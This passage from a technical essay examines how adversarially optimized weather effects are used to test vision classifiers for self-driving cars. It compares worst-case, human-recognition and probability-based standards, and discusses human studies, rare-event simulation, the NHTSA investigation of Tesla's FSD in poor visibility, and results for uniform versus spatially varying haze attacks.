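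They classify the changes an attacker may make by what the attacker needs. Someone streaming a stolen boxing match must keep it watchable but can otherwise crop or distort it freely. Someone in disguise only has to avoid looking suspicious to a guard. A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement. They found no convincing case in which an attacker needs a change to be completely invisible to people, although most of the defences they surveyed assumed a requirement close to this.

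Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers describe an attacker who adds subtle marks to a sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car must handle a missing sign anyway.

FogFool has a similar problem. Zhuang and colleagues describe an attacker who blends fog into a satellite image before the classifier receives it. An attacker with that much access could substitute another image. Fog makes sense if the attacker also has to avoid making a human viewer suspicious, but then it only has to look real to that viewer, even if the atmosphere could not produce it.

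The paper's discussion of whether the attacker or the defender moves first is its most useful part for natural weather. A procedure for generating inputs that doesn't depend on the defender's model defines a fixed distribution, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. Only an attacker who sees the finished model can keep adapting to it. Weather belongs to the first kind because it doesn't react to a new version of the classifier, though it may change with the season and the climate. Schmalfuss and colleagues accept part of this when they call manipulating real weather "clearly impossible", though they still defend their attack as a test of worst-case conditions.

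*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a method for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, makes a similar distinction between malicious attacks and natural disturbances such as sensor noise. In its worked example, the risk analysis rates the likelihood of deliberate adversarial examples as negligible, so the safety case can set them aside. The example bases its natural disturbances on the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Optimized weather fits neither category, because it has no attacker and isn't a sample of natural conditions.

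### A flaw whether or not nature finds it

Gilmer and colleagues exempt research with other motives from their demand. Their conclusion also contains the best reply to the objection, which is that errors an optimizer finds "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. A classifier that mislabels a dog because of faint snow is not relying on what makes the animal a dog, and that is a defect even if no snowfall ever exposes it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) also lists both security and the study of a network's intrinsic behaviour as reasons for worst-case tests.

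In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate how easily random tests miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes a billion in about 13 months, so such failures matter for a fleet of vehicles. They argue that if a determined search finds no failure, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't cause one.

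If a thorough search fails to break the model, that is evidence that the model withstands every pattern in the perturbation set, including the natural ones. A successful search shows only that at least one harmful pattern exists, and that pattern may have a probability of one in a billion or one in 10⁵⁶. Gilmer and colleagues cite a synthetic dataset on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Nearly all published results on optimized weather are successful attacks, so they show that harmful patterns exist but not how often they occur.

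Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of failure are related. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial errors and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon. The motion-estimation experiments by Schmalfuss and colleagues are consistent with this. When they added random snow to half the frames in one stage of a program's training, its error fell from 4.2 to 0.9 pixels under random snow and from 9.9 to 3.8 under optimized snow. The program also became slightly more accurate on ordinary video.

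How much the reply should influence engineering depends on the drawbacks of the repair. Adding random snow in training had almost none in that case. In tests by Kang and colleagues, AugMix, a training method that mixes simple random alterations of each image, raised ResNet-50's score against optimized fog from 15.8 to 28.6, where 100 would match a model trained on the attack itself. It also raised accuracy on clean photographs from 94.2% to 95.1%. A defect that can be reduced with so few drawbacks is worth reducing, regardless of how likely it is to occur outdoors.

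Training against optimized pixel noise produced one of the best average scores across the six attacks, but it raised errors on clean photographs from 13% to 23%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defended model is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. For weather, the corresponding figure is the share of images in which harmful patterns occur naturally. If that share is close to the toy model's 3 in 10,000, a driver would be safer with the undefended classifier.

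## The view that the limit is what people can still recognize

Some researchers would allow any optimized weather, even weather that could not occur outdoors, as long as a person can still recognize what the picture shows. On this view, if a driver can tell that there is a car behind the snow, a system that takes over the driver's job should be able to tell too.

Researchers can check whether a scene is still recognizable by asking people, without weather records or a model of the atmosphere. Human sight is also a natural baseline for driving, because people designed signs, brake lights and lane markings for other people to see. Proponents can also answer the objection from coincidence, because a model that fails on a recognizable scene breaks the requirement even if nature would produce that snowfall only once in 10⁵⁶ draws.

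*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) made the idea precise enough for a program to check.

### Measuring how much an image has changed

A requirement of this kind needs a limit on how far an image may change, and the settings of the simulator are a poor way to express it. Brightening a dark photograph can help the viewer, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can hide the object. Hu, Salay and colleagues use a measure they call visual change:

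Δv = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's information a viewer could still extract from the altered image. Visual change runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total loss) and counts as 0 if the alteration is invisible or improves the picture.

VIF treats a distortion as a weakening of local contrast plus some random noise, and it treats the viewer's eye as a further source of noise. Fog fits this description fairly well. It multiplies the difference in brightness between two neighbouring points by the transmission t, and it adds nearly the same amount of its own light to both. If the contrast in a patch of the image has S times the power of the eye's noise, the information that reaches the viewer is proportional to log(1 + S). Fog reduces the power to t²S, so

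VIF = log(1 + t²S) / log(1 + S)

For example, if S = 1,000 and everything in a scene is 20 metres away in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, t is 30% and the visual change is 0.35. At 50 metres, t is 5% and the visual change is 0.82. At 100 metres, the visual change is 0.999.

Δv is a single number for the whole image, but a real street has objects at many distances. It can be low because the kerb in the foreground is sharp, even when fog completely hides a pedestrian. Snow fits the description less well than fog, since a flake covers what is behind it.

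### From human answers to a requirement

Hu, Salay and colleagues used a checklist of computer vision hazards to choose eight alterations that could contribute to an accident: frost, defocus blur, contrast, brightness, two kinds of colour change, JPEG compression and random noise. The list does not include fog, snow or rain.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then said whether the picture showed a car. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers then sorted the images by visual change and found the point at which accuracy was statistically significantly lower than on the originals.

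The first requirement uses this point as its threshold. Up to that amount of visual change, the model must be at least as accurate as it is on the original images. A second requirement concerns consistency and can be checked without correct labels. Up to a separate threshold, the model must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for the 5% of images that changed least.

The accuracy thresholds were 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.77 for contrast. Contrast is the closest of the eight to uniform fog. If the contrast threshold also held for fog, by the formula above the requirement would cover a scene up to about 46 metres away when visibility is 50 metres, or 33 metres if S is only 100.

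These values are high partly because the question was easy, since people need much less detail to spot a car than to tell a van from an ambulance. They also depend on the photographs used. The threshold for frost was 0.84 here but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, a collection of very low-resolution pictures. Applying the method to fog on a motorway would require repeating the experiment with motorway pictures.

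None of the 13 classifiers met the requirements with 95% confidence, but on the larger ImageNet photographs they missed the accuracy requirement by about half a percentage point or less. For example, ResNet-50 was correct on the car question for 99.57% of the originals and 99.07% of the frosted images.

The test draws its settings at random and averages the results, so a model could pass even if every photograph had some frost pattern that made the model fail but left the car easy for a person to recognize. Applying the same principle to optimized weather is much stricter, because the model must then be correct on every recognizable image in the perturbation set.

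### The gap over the whole range

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared networks with people at every level of visual change instead of using a single threshold. They recruited 7,718 people and tested 14 alterations, including frost and six kinds of blur but again no fog or snow. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 labels, giving about 70,000 answers on altered images.

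For each alteration, the researchers plot accuracy against visual change and measure the area under the curve. This is the average accuracy if every level of visual change is equally common. They then compare the model with people:

score = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under people's curve)

The lead counts only the parts of the range where people are more accurate. A score of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every level.

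| Alteration | People | ResNet-50 | Score | ResNet-50 after retraining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 81% | 43% | 0.52 | 58% | 0.69 |
| Glass blur | 82% | 47% | 0.57 | 65% | 0.77 |
| Median blur | 84% | 53% | 0.64 | 69% | 0.83 |

The percentages are average accuracies, and those for people were calculated from the published scores. Shen and colleagues used about 12,000 training images altered this way for the retraining.

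The gap here is far larger than half a percentage point because the task has 16 answers and the range extends to the complete loss of the image. No search was involved, so random settings can do severe harm if the range is wide enough. The random snow that barely affected ResNet-50 in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests must have been mild.

None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the full range of visual change, and the gap was largest for blur. But on one kind of random noise, the three best models were more accurate than people when visual change exceeded 0.85, where human accuracy falls quickly. An image can therefore contain usable information that people miss, so a limit based on human sight may set too low a standard for machines.

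### People looking at optimized snow

Both of these studies used random alterations, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues used optimized images in their human study. Paid raters chose a label from a list or marked the image as too corrupted. Each result is the majority vote of four raters.

| Images | Correct | Marked corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
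| Wood (rings like wood grain) | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Glitch (shifted colours in horizontal bars) | 80.2% | 16.0% |
| Average over all eight attacks | 91.2% | 4.5% |

The eight individual accuracies average 90.8%, so the published average is slightly too high. By either figure, most of the images remained recognizable. On snow of the same strength, ResNet-50 scored 0.1%. The best result in the main comparison was 30.2%, from a ConvNeXt (a more recent classifier) trained against pixel noise.

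The study's design explains part of this difference. The instructions told raters that one of the labels was present in the image and encouraged them to look up unfamiliar ones. Raters spent about four seconds on each image. Someone who sees a furry shape behind the flakes can pick "chow dog" from a list even if they couldn't name the breed unaided. The list came from a subset of ImageNet (the paper gives its size as both 100 and 200 classes), while the models chose among all 1,000 classes.

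The attack also optimized the snow against a classifier, not against the raters, so a closer comparison is with a second classifier shown snow optimized against the first. In a separate test, Kaufmann and colleagues optimized snow against ResNet-50 and showed it to a small ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt's accuracy was 82.1% on clean images, 81.4% under random snow and 65.2% under the transferred snow. It lost about 17 percentage points, compared with about 5 for people. The raters still did better, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 90.0% and 0.1%.

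How often raters marked images as corrupted is a poor measure of how hard the snow was to see through. They did so less often for snowy images than for clean ones, and the instructions asked them to avoid the option unless necessary. If no image is counted in both columns, the remaining 0.4% of clean images and 6.8% of snowy ones received a wrong label. This would mean that when snow misled people, they usually named the wrong object instead of marking the image as corrupted.

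The study covered only the medium budget and the eight attacks in the benchmark's headline score, which excludes fog and blur. It therefore supports the claim that people can recognize objects in moderately strong optimized snow. Testing the same claim for optimized fog would require a separate experiment, preferably one in which people name the object without choosing from a list.

### Where recognition and real weather differ

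Raters recognized objects behind wood grain slightly more often than behind snow. If recognition is the only limit, wood grain over a photograph is at least as fair a test as snow, although no weather produces it. Supporters of this view can accept that because they are describing what a system should be able to do, not predicting the conditions it will encounter.

People who hold this view need another reason to work on snow before wood grain. Hu, Salay and colleagues themselves note that heavy snow may matter less for self-driving cars in the tropics, and Shen and colleagues suggest giving it more weight for systems in the Arctic. Those weights have to be based on the local weather, since people can recognize a car in snow equally well in either place.

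Real fog can also prevent people from recognizing objects, as in the earlier example of the lorry hidden at twice the visibility distance. A requirement limited to what people can recognize does not cover that case, even though the lorry is still in the system's path.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, make this boundary explicit. They rank 65 combinations of distortion and strength by how difficult people find them. For each, they convert accuracy to log-odds and measure how far the average falls, in units of the normal variation between people viewing undistorted images. People did better than chance in 54 of the 65. The study excludes settings at which people only guess, because comparing the mistakes of people and models is uninformative when both are guessing. That is sensible for studying how vision works, but a safety test with the same exclusion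 would omit the densest fog, where a car most needs to act.

Within the range that people can handle, they often outperformed the models under strong blur. People's errors also tended to overlap more with other people's errors than with the models' errors. A model can therefore match a driver's overall accuracy and still miss cars that the driver would see. However, the models tested were CLIP, BLIP and older classifiers, and newer models have changed the comparison.

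### Newer models and human sight

People no longer generally see better than machines when images are randomly distorted, although the case for a human limit depends on their doing so. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people in a laboratory, with 11,400 trials in total, and compared them with 58 vision models as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Participants had 2.5 seconds to view each image and chose from 16 classes.

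The researchers invented six distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical lines and pasted stickers. They avoided ordinary blur and weather effects because training images from the web already include many of them. On three of the distortions, the best model performed about as well as the best person, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical-line distortion. On the other three, the best model was far ahead. The models' pattern of mistakes differed from people's, which suggests that they used different cues.

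Results from 2026 depend heavily on the task. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models all scored 0.2 to 3.5 points above humans on understanding documents, charts and infographics. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 problems that require looking back and forth across an image, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Both models now have successors, but the task is still relevant because a driver searching a foggy junction has to look around in much the same way. Tests that ask for one label per picture do not measure this ability.

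*DistortBench* (2026) compares how well people and models name the distortion in an image, rather than the object. At least two of its three annotators correctly identified motion blur in only 9 of 14 images. People can evidently see that a picture is poor without knowing what is wrong with it.

These results weaken the assumption that people handle random distortions better than models do. But none of them involves optimized weather, so they don't show whether a current model would withstand snow optimized to fool it.

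### Slowing down

Drivers who can't make out the road ahead slow down, leave more room or stop instead of having to guess what is there. Each of these responses makes a failure to recognize something less dangerous, but the labelling experiments don't measure them. The experiments also count every wrong answer equally, whether a participant reports a car that isn't there or misses one that is.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a false alarm may cause an unnecessary slowdown, while a missed pedestrian can mean a collision and leaves no trace while the system is running. The paper proposes a way to adjust the balance between these two errors for each detection without changing the detector itself. Its simpler baseline sets how confident the detector must be before it reports an object in each kind of weather. This baseline kept misses within a 20% limit in every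 weather category of one collection of bad-weather photographs, whereas a single setting for all weather failed in fog. In exchange, false alarms ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image across the experiments, and the upper end is too many for a car to brake for each one and still make progress.

A more selective response requires the system to detect when its vision is poor. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tests this by asking models to predict how much accuracy they will lose as images become blurred, noisy or low in resolution. For nearly every model, the average loss of the other models was a more accurate prediction than the model's own. Proprietary models predicted their losses better than open ones, but no better than that average. A car that used such a model to decide when to slow down would do better to rely on other models' test results than on the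 model's own estimate.

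## The view that only likely weather matters

A budget on the weather settings and a limit based on human recognition both ignore how often a camera on the road encounters the resulting weather. This frequency is essential to anyone who measures safety by the number of accidents, because a weekly failure is worse than an equally harmful one that happens once in a million years. On this view, a worst case is of little use without a probability.

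Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the main reason for this view in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. In many fields, a search can almost always find a failure. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve into another car's lane too late for any software to avoid a collision. Developers learn little from such a failure unless they know how likely it is.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing still searches for failures, but it prefers the likely ones. A simulator runs the system step by step, and at each step t a search program chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement. The simulator also contains a probability model p(x | s), which gives the likelihood of each disturbance when the simulation is in state s. The search solves this problem:

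maximize ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), provided that the run ends in a failure

Lee and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. At each step the reward is the logarithm of p(xₜ | sₜ). A run that ends in a failure earns a large bonus, and any other run loses points according to how far it was from failing. The logarithms sum to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total.

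Suppose that a car fails after either one sudden change in the fog of 4 standard deviations or four successive changes of 1.5 standard deviations each. If the changes follow independent normal distributions, each one lowers the log-likelihood by half the square of its size in standard deviations. The sudden change lowers it by 8 and the four smaller changes lower it by 4.5 in total, so the gradual sequence is exp(3.5), or about 33, times as likely. Adaptive stress testing would therefore report the gradual sequence.

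The method comes from aviation. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also describe a version that runs two systems in parallel and searches for likely scenarios in which one fails and the other does not. A car maker could use this version to find fog in which its new software fails but its old software does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and, using deep reinforcement learning, found failures that were more probable than those found by the earlier tree search. It leaves more realistic sensor models to later work, and any test of weather would need them.

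Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time, which suits sensor noise better than fog. If the simulator drew the fog density afresh at every step, and thick fog had a 1% chance each time, ten thick steps in a row would have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Real fog that is thick now will probably still be thick a second later. A simulator can account for this by keeping the current density in the state s and treating only the change in density as the disturbance.

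The view has a more serious problem when the weather has many free settings. In the toy model of coin-tossed cells, every pattern has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ, so a search for the most likely failure would not rule out the worst pattern. Harm on that scale is improbable because so few patterns cause it, and a researcher can find that out only by adding up the probabilities of all the patterns that fail.

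### Estimating how often failures occur

Rare-event simulation estimates that total. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, define the quantity as

p_γ = P₀(f(X) ≤ γ)

Here X is everything random in the simulation, and P₀ is its distribution in ordinary traffic. The function f measures how safe a run was, for instance by the shortest time to a collision, and a run counts as dangerous if f is at or below the threshold γ.

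Plain random simulation is a slow way to estimate a small probability. If the true value is one in a million, an estimate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. Importance sampling saves time by drawing the runs from another distribution, q, that produces trouble more often, and then correcting for the exaggeration:

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[f(Xᵢ) ≤ γ] · p₀(Xᵢ)/q(Xᵢ)

The bracket equals 1 for a dangerous run and 0 for any other. The ratio gives each dangerous run less weight if q produces it more often than ordinary traffic would. O'Kelly and colleagues choose q with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the distribution towards the most dangerous runs found so far. On a simulated highway, the method was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random sampling. Lee and colleagues object that the approach does not use the order of events.

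For example, thick fog might occur in 1 of every 10,000 natural runs, while the tester sets q so that it occurs in half of the simulated runs. In 10,000 simulated runs, 5,000 then have thick fog. If 50 of these fail, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce 50 failures.

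The same example shows how much the estimate can depend on a single run. A run in ordinary weather has a weight of about 2, because q samples such weather half as often as it really occurs. If one of these runs failed, the estimate would rise from one in a million to about one in 5,000. A tester who chooses q expecting all failures to come from fog may miss a more common cause.

### Ignoring a chosen share of the weather

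Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, apply probability to one image at a time. They wrote their condition for changes to pixels. With a weather simulator A, it becomes

P(f(A(x, δ)) = y) ≥ 1 − ρ

The classifier f must give the right answer y for all but a share ρ of the weather settings δ, which are drawn from a distribution the researcher fixes beforehand. With ρ = 1%, the classifier may fail on 10 of every 1,000 fogs over a given photograph. With ρ = 0, it must be right under every fog that has any real chance of being drawn, which is practically the worst-case test.

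Robey and colleagues apply a similar idea to training. Worst-case training reduces the highest loss in the perturbation set, while their method reduces the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. They propose this because worst-case training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, even when the harmful settings make up a tiny part of the set. In the toy model with 64 cells, roughly 0.004% of patterns do at least half as much harm as the worst one, so a classifier that failed only on those patterns would pass with ρ = 0.01%.

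This definition leaves the researcher to choose how to sample the weather and what share of failures to tolerate, and both choices affect what a pass means for driving. If the researcher draws fog densities uniformly, dense fog will be as common in the test as light mist. A small tolerated share can also allow many failures in use, since 1% of a billion pictures is 10 million.

### Recent tests with weather

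Some recent work does attach error rates to kinds of weather. To set its confidence threshold for fog, rain, snow or sand, the baseline in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* takes n labelled pictures of that weather, measures the average share of objects missed at each threshold, R, and keeps the strictest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

α is the permitted miss rate. If a new picture is like a random draw from the same collection, the expected share of missed objects is at most α. With 100 pictures and α = 20%, the measured share must be at most 19.2%.

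The formula also makes strict guarantees hard to obtain for rare weather. Even if the detector misses nothing, the term 1/(n + 1) remains, so a guarantee of one in a million requires at least 999,999 pictures of that weather. DAWN, the collection of bad-weather traffic photographs used in the paper, has 1,027 pictures across all four kinds of weather.

The threshold also has to be set in the same weather in which it is used. In a second collection, a threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, well above the 20% limit. A car using this method therefore has to identify the current weather, and the paper reports that its camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog.

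Other tests cover a wide range of weather without accounting for how likely each condition is. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction. Fog and a low sun reduced the performance of the five detectors most. They set the fog density to 0%, 33% or 67% equally often, so two thirds of the runs were foggy. This is a good way to find out which conditions matter, but the share of failed runs can't be used as a failure rate on the road.

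The difference can be large. Suppose a detector fails in 30% of foggy runs and 0.1% of clear ones. It would fail in 20% of all runs on a grid like this, but in 0.4% of runs on a road with fog 1% of the time.

### One in a million, and a billion frames

A fleet of 10,000 cars, each recording 30 frames per second, records a billion frames in less than an hour. Even if the probability of failure is only one in a million per frame, about 1,000 of those frames will fail. The average is the same whether the failures are scattered or grouped, but the danger depends heavily on how they are grouped.

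| Length of each error | Number of errors in a billion frames | Distance covered during each error at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 1,000 | 0.45 metres |
| 1 second | 33 | 13 metres |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 134 metres |

Vassilev and colleagues give a formula for a comfortable stop that puts these distances in perspective:

stopping distance = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

The speed s is in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the friction of the road. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. The car travels less than half a metre during a one-frame error, and software that tracks objects from frame to frame can usually make up for it. After a ten-second error, the car is long past the point where it had to brake.

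Short errors can still matter if they happen as a car approaches a sign. Vassilev and colleagues require the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car is within stopping distance of the sign, and to stay there as the car approaches. They warn that a sudden drop could make the car stop braking too early.

If frames failed independently, errors would almost never last long. The chance that two particular neighbouring frames both fail would be one in a trillion, so only about one in 1,000 sequences of a billion frames would include such a pair. Thirty failures in a row would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

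Real frames are far from independent. Two consecutive frames, taken half a metre apart, show nearly the same scene, and the same model processes both. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that weather "persists for minutes", and ten minutes of fog fill 18,000 frames. A billion frames contain only about 56,000 ten-minute stretches, so they sample far fewer than a billion weather situations. Cars in the same fog with the same software may also fail together.

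How much weight to give optimized snow also depends on how long the errors it causes last. The search tunes thousands of flakes to fit one image or a short sequence. A moment later the flakes have fallen and the car has moved, so natural snow would have to form another harmful pattern by chance for the error to continue. Thick fog can keep contrast low without any such coincidence. Errors that last long enough to cause a crash are therefore more likely to come from how dense the weather is than from its exact pattern, unless some patterns stay harmful as they move.

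### The stated conditions of use

A system's probability of failure also depends on where and when it drives. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as road types, speeds, times of day and weather. If a developer limits a system to visibility above 200 metres, dense fog no longer counts towards the failure rate within the domain. Testers therefore have a principled reason to leave out weather that falls outside the domain.

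This works only if something stops the system from driving outside its domain. Fog can begin in the next dip in the road, and a car that doesn't detect it will continue as before. On a wet road with 50 metres of visibility, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about the whole visible distance to stop. The car has to detect the fog before it can slow down or hand over to the driver, so the safety analysis should cover failures to detect fog even if it doesn't cover driving in fog.

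ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise although nothing in the car is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. A triggering condition, in the standard's terms, is a feature of the driving situation that sets off such a hazard. Developers who follow the standard look for design weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and judge whether the resulting risk is acceptable. They test the hazardous situations they know about, gather evidence that the risk from unknown ones is low enough, and keep monitoring the cars after release.

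Optimized weather doesn't fit easily into this scheme. A developer can use "light snow at dusk" as a triggering condition because they can estimate how often it occurs and stage it on a test track. They can't do this with one exact arrangement of 3,000 flakes. A search result is useful here if someone can trace the failure to a feature that is fairly common in real snow, such as many bright flakes in front of a road sign.

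### The investigation of Tesla in poor visibility

On 17 October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) after four crashes in reduced visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. Since 2021 Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Its software is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough.

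Tesla's FSD software allegedly fails to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not warn that the cameras were performing poorly until immediately before impact. In some of them, it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024 and judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

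On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles. In July the agency sent Tesla 24 sets of questions. Tesla asked for more time on eight, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those answers to 23 September. As of early December 2026, the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

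The case supports the view that likely weather should come first. The crashes happened in conditions that nobody had searched for. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common" in driving. They also last much longer than one frame. A test on ordinary fog and low sun that checked whether the warning came in time would have been closer to these crashes than a search over individual snowflakes.

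But the agency can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes without knowing how far FSD drives in reduced visibility. It asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, so that it can separate FSD from manual driving, but it did not ask for mileage by weather in that question. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels may have led to under-reporting. To judge whether FSD makes fog more dangerous, the agency would also need comparable figures for people driving in the same conditions.

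The letter quotes a post in which Tesla states that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario "no matter how rare". At an average of 30 mph, one camera per car at 30 frames per second would record about 1.8 billion frames over that distance. A fleet of this size certainly meets rare weather, but that does not show whether the software handles it. NHTSA asks Tesla whether the claim is accurate.

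### What weather records leave out

Critics of this view can accept that probabilities matter but doubt that anyone has the right ones. A weather station may report a visibility of 200 metres, but a camera's image also depends on the sun's position, the shape of the fog bank, dirt on the windscreen and everything in the scene. A full calculation multiplies the probability of the weather by the probability of each image given that weather, and the second probability usually comes from a simulator. The estimated likelihood of a failure therefore depends on the simulator, whose images may not match what a real camera records.

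Some of the relevant conditions barely appear in weather records. Airport instruments don't measure glare on a particular windscreen, and a station on a hill may miss the fog in the valley. Vassilev and colleagues set fog as a percentage in a driving simulator. Someone would have to convert those percentages to visibility in metres before using weather records to estimate how common such fog is.

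The method needs the most precision for rare weather, which is the hardest to estimate. Ten years of hourly records contain 87,600 observations. A condition that occurs in one hour out of a million comes up about once in 114 years, so most ten-year records would not include it. Testers then have to estimate its probability by extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

The choice of curve strongly affects the estimated probability of rare weather. A normal distribution and a logistic distribution, both bell-shaped, can have the same mean and standard deviation. The probability of a value more than one standard deviation above the mean is then similar, at 16% for the normal and 14% for the logistic. Beyond five standard deviations, the logistic probability is about 400 times as high. An estimate of one failure in a million could become one in 2,500 with no change to the car or the simulator.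 Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake, because every run uses the same assumed distribution.

Adaptive stress testing depends less on exact probabilities because it ranks failures and need not estimate the total probability of failure. A wrong probability distribution can still change the ranking, so testers can repeat the search under several plausible distributions and prioritize failures that rank high under all of them.

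Places of use and the climate also change. A detector might fail once in 10,000 frames in fog and once in 10 million elsewhere. With fog 1% of the time, its overall rate is about 1.1 in a million. If its maker starts selling it in a region with fog 5% of the time, the rate rises to about 5.1 in a million, though the detector is the same. A developer can prepare for this by reporting the failure rate for each kind of weather separately, so that others can apply the weights for their own roads:

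P(failure) = Σ_w P(w) · P(failure | w)

Here w ranges over the kinds of weather. Adjusting the weights P(w) for the season, the route or a changing climate doesn't require retesting the detector, but this works only if each category means the same thing everywhere. A rate measured in thin daytime fog may be far too low for a region where "fog" usually means dense fog before sunrise.

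## Does the harm survive when the physics is tightened?

The toy model suggests that optimized weather is harmful mainly because the search can set thousands of values separately. If so, a simulator that allows fewer patterns should produce less harmful weather. The cleanest test is the haze attack by Gao and colleagues, who ran it on the same photographs and classifiers with uniform haze and with haze that could vary across the picture.

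### Uniform haze and varying haze

Both versions use the fog equation with the same estimated distances and start from a brightness A of 0.9 and a density β of 0.1. In the uniform version, the search adjusts only these two numbers. In each of ten rounds, it calculates how the loss would change if A or β rose slightly, adds each result to a running total for that number, and moves the number by 0.01, up if its total is positive and down if it is negative.

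In the varying version, every pixel has its own brightness A′ and density β′. Adjusting these directly gave noisy pictures, so the simulator first smooths both maps with a Gaussian filter:

A = A′ ∗ f_A,  β = β′ ∗ f_β,  t = exp(−βd)

The symbol ∗ stands for filtering. The gradient passes back through the filters, so the search finds patterns that are still harmful after smoothing. The steps have the same size and number as before, and averaging values within a range gives a value within that range. The haze can therefore be arranged more freely than in the uniform version, but it can be no thicker or brighter at any single pixel.

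The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs on which each attack succeeded, and the average when the search had tuned the haze to one of the other three classifiers.

| Classifier | Uniform haze | Uniform, tuned to others | Varying haze | Varying, tuned to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.88% | 2.3% | 99.22% | 32.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.37% | 4.0% | 99.48% | 35.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 8.15% | 6.4% | 96.40% | 43.1% |
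| MobileNet-V2 | 9.07% | 6.7% | 99.95% | 38.5% |

In a second collection, uniform haze fooled the classifiers on 6.28% to 17.40% of the images, and varying haze fooled them on at least 99.43%. The collection has 1,000 images, but the published percentages match a total of 701, so Gao and colleagues seem to have counted only images that the classifiers recognized without haze.

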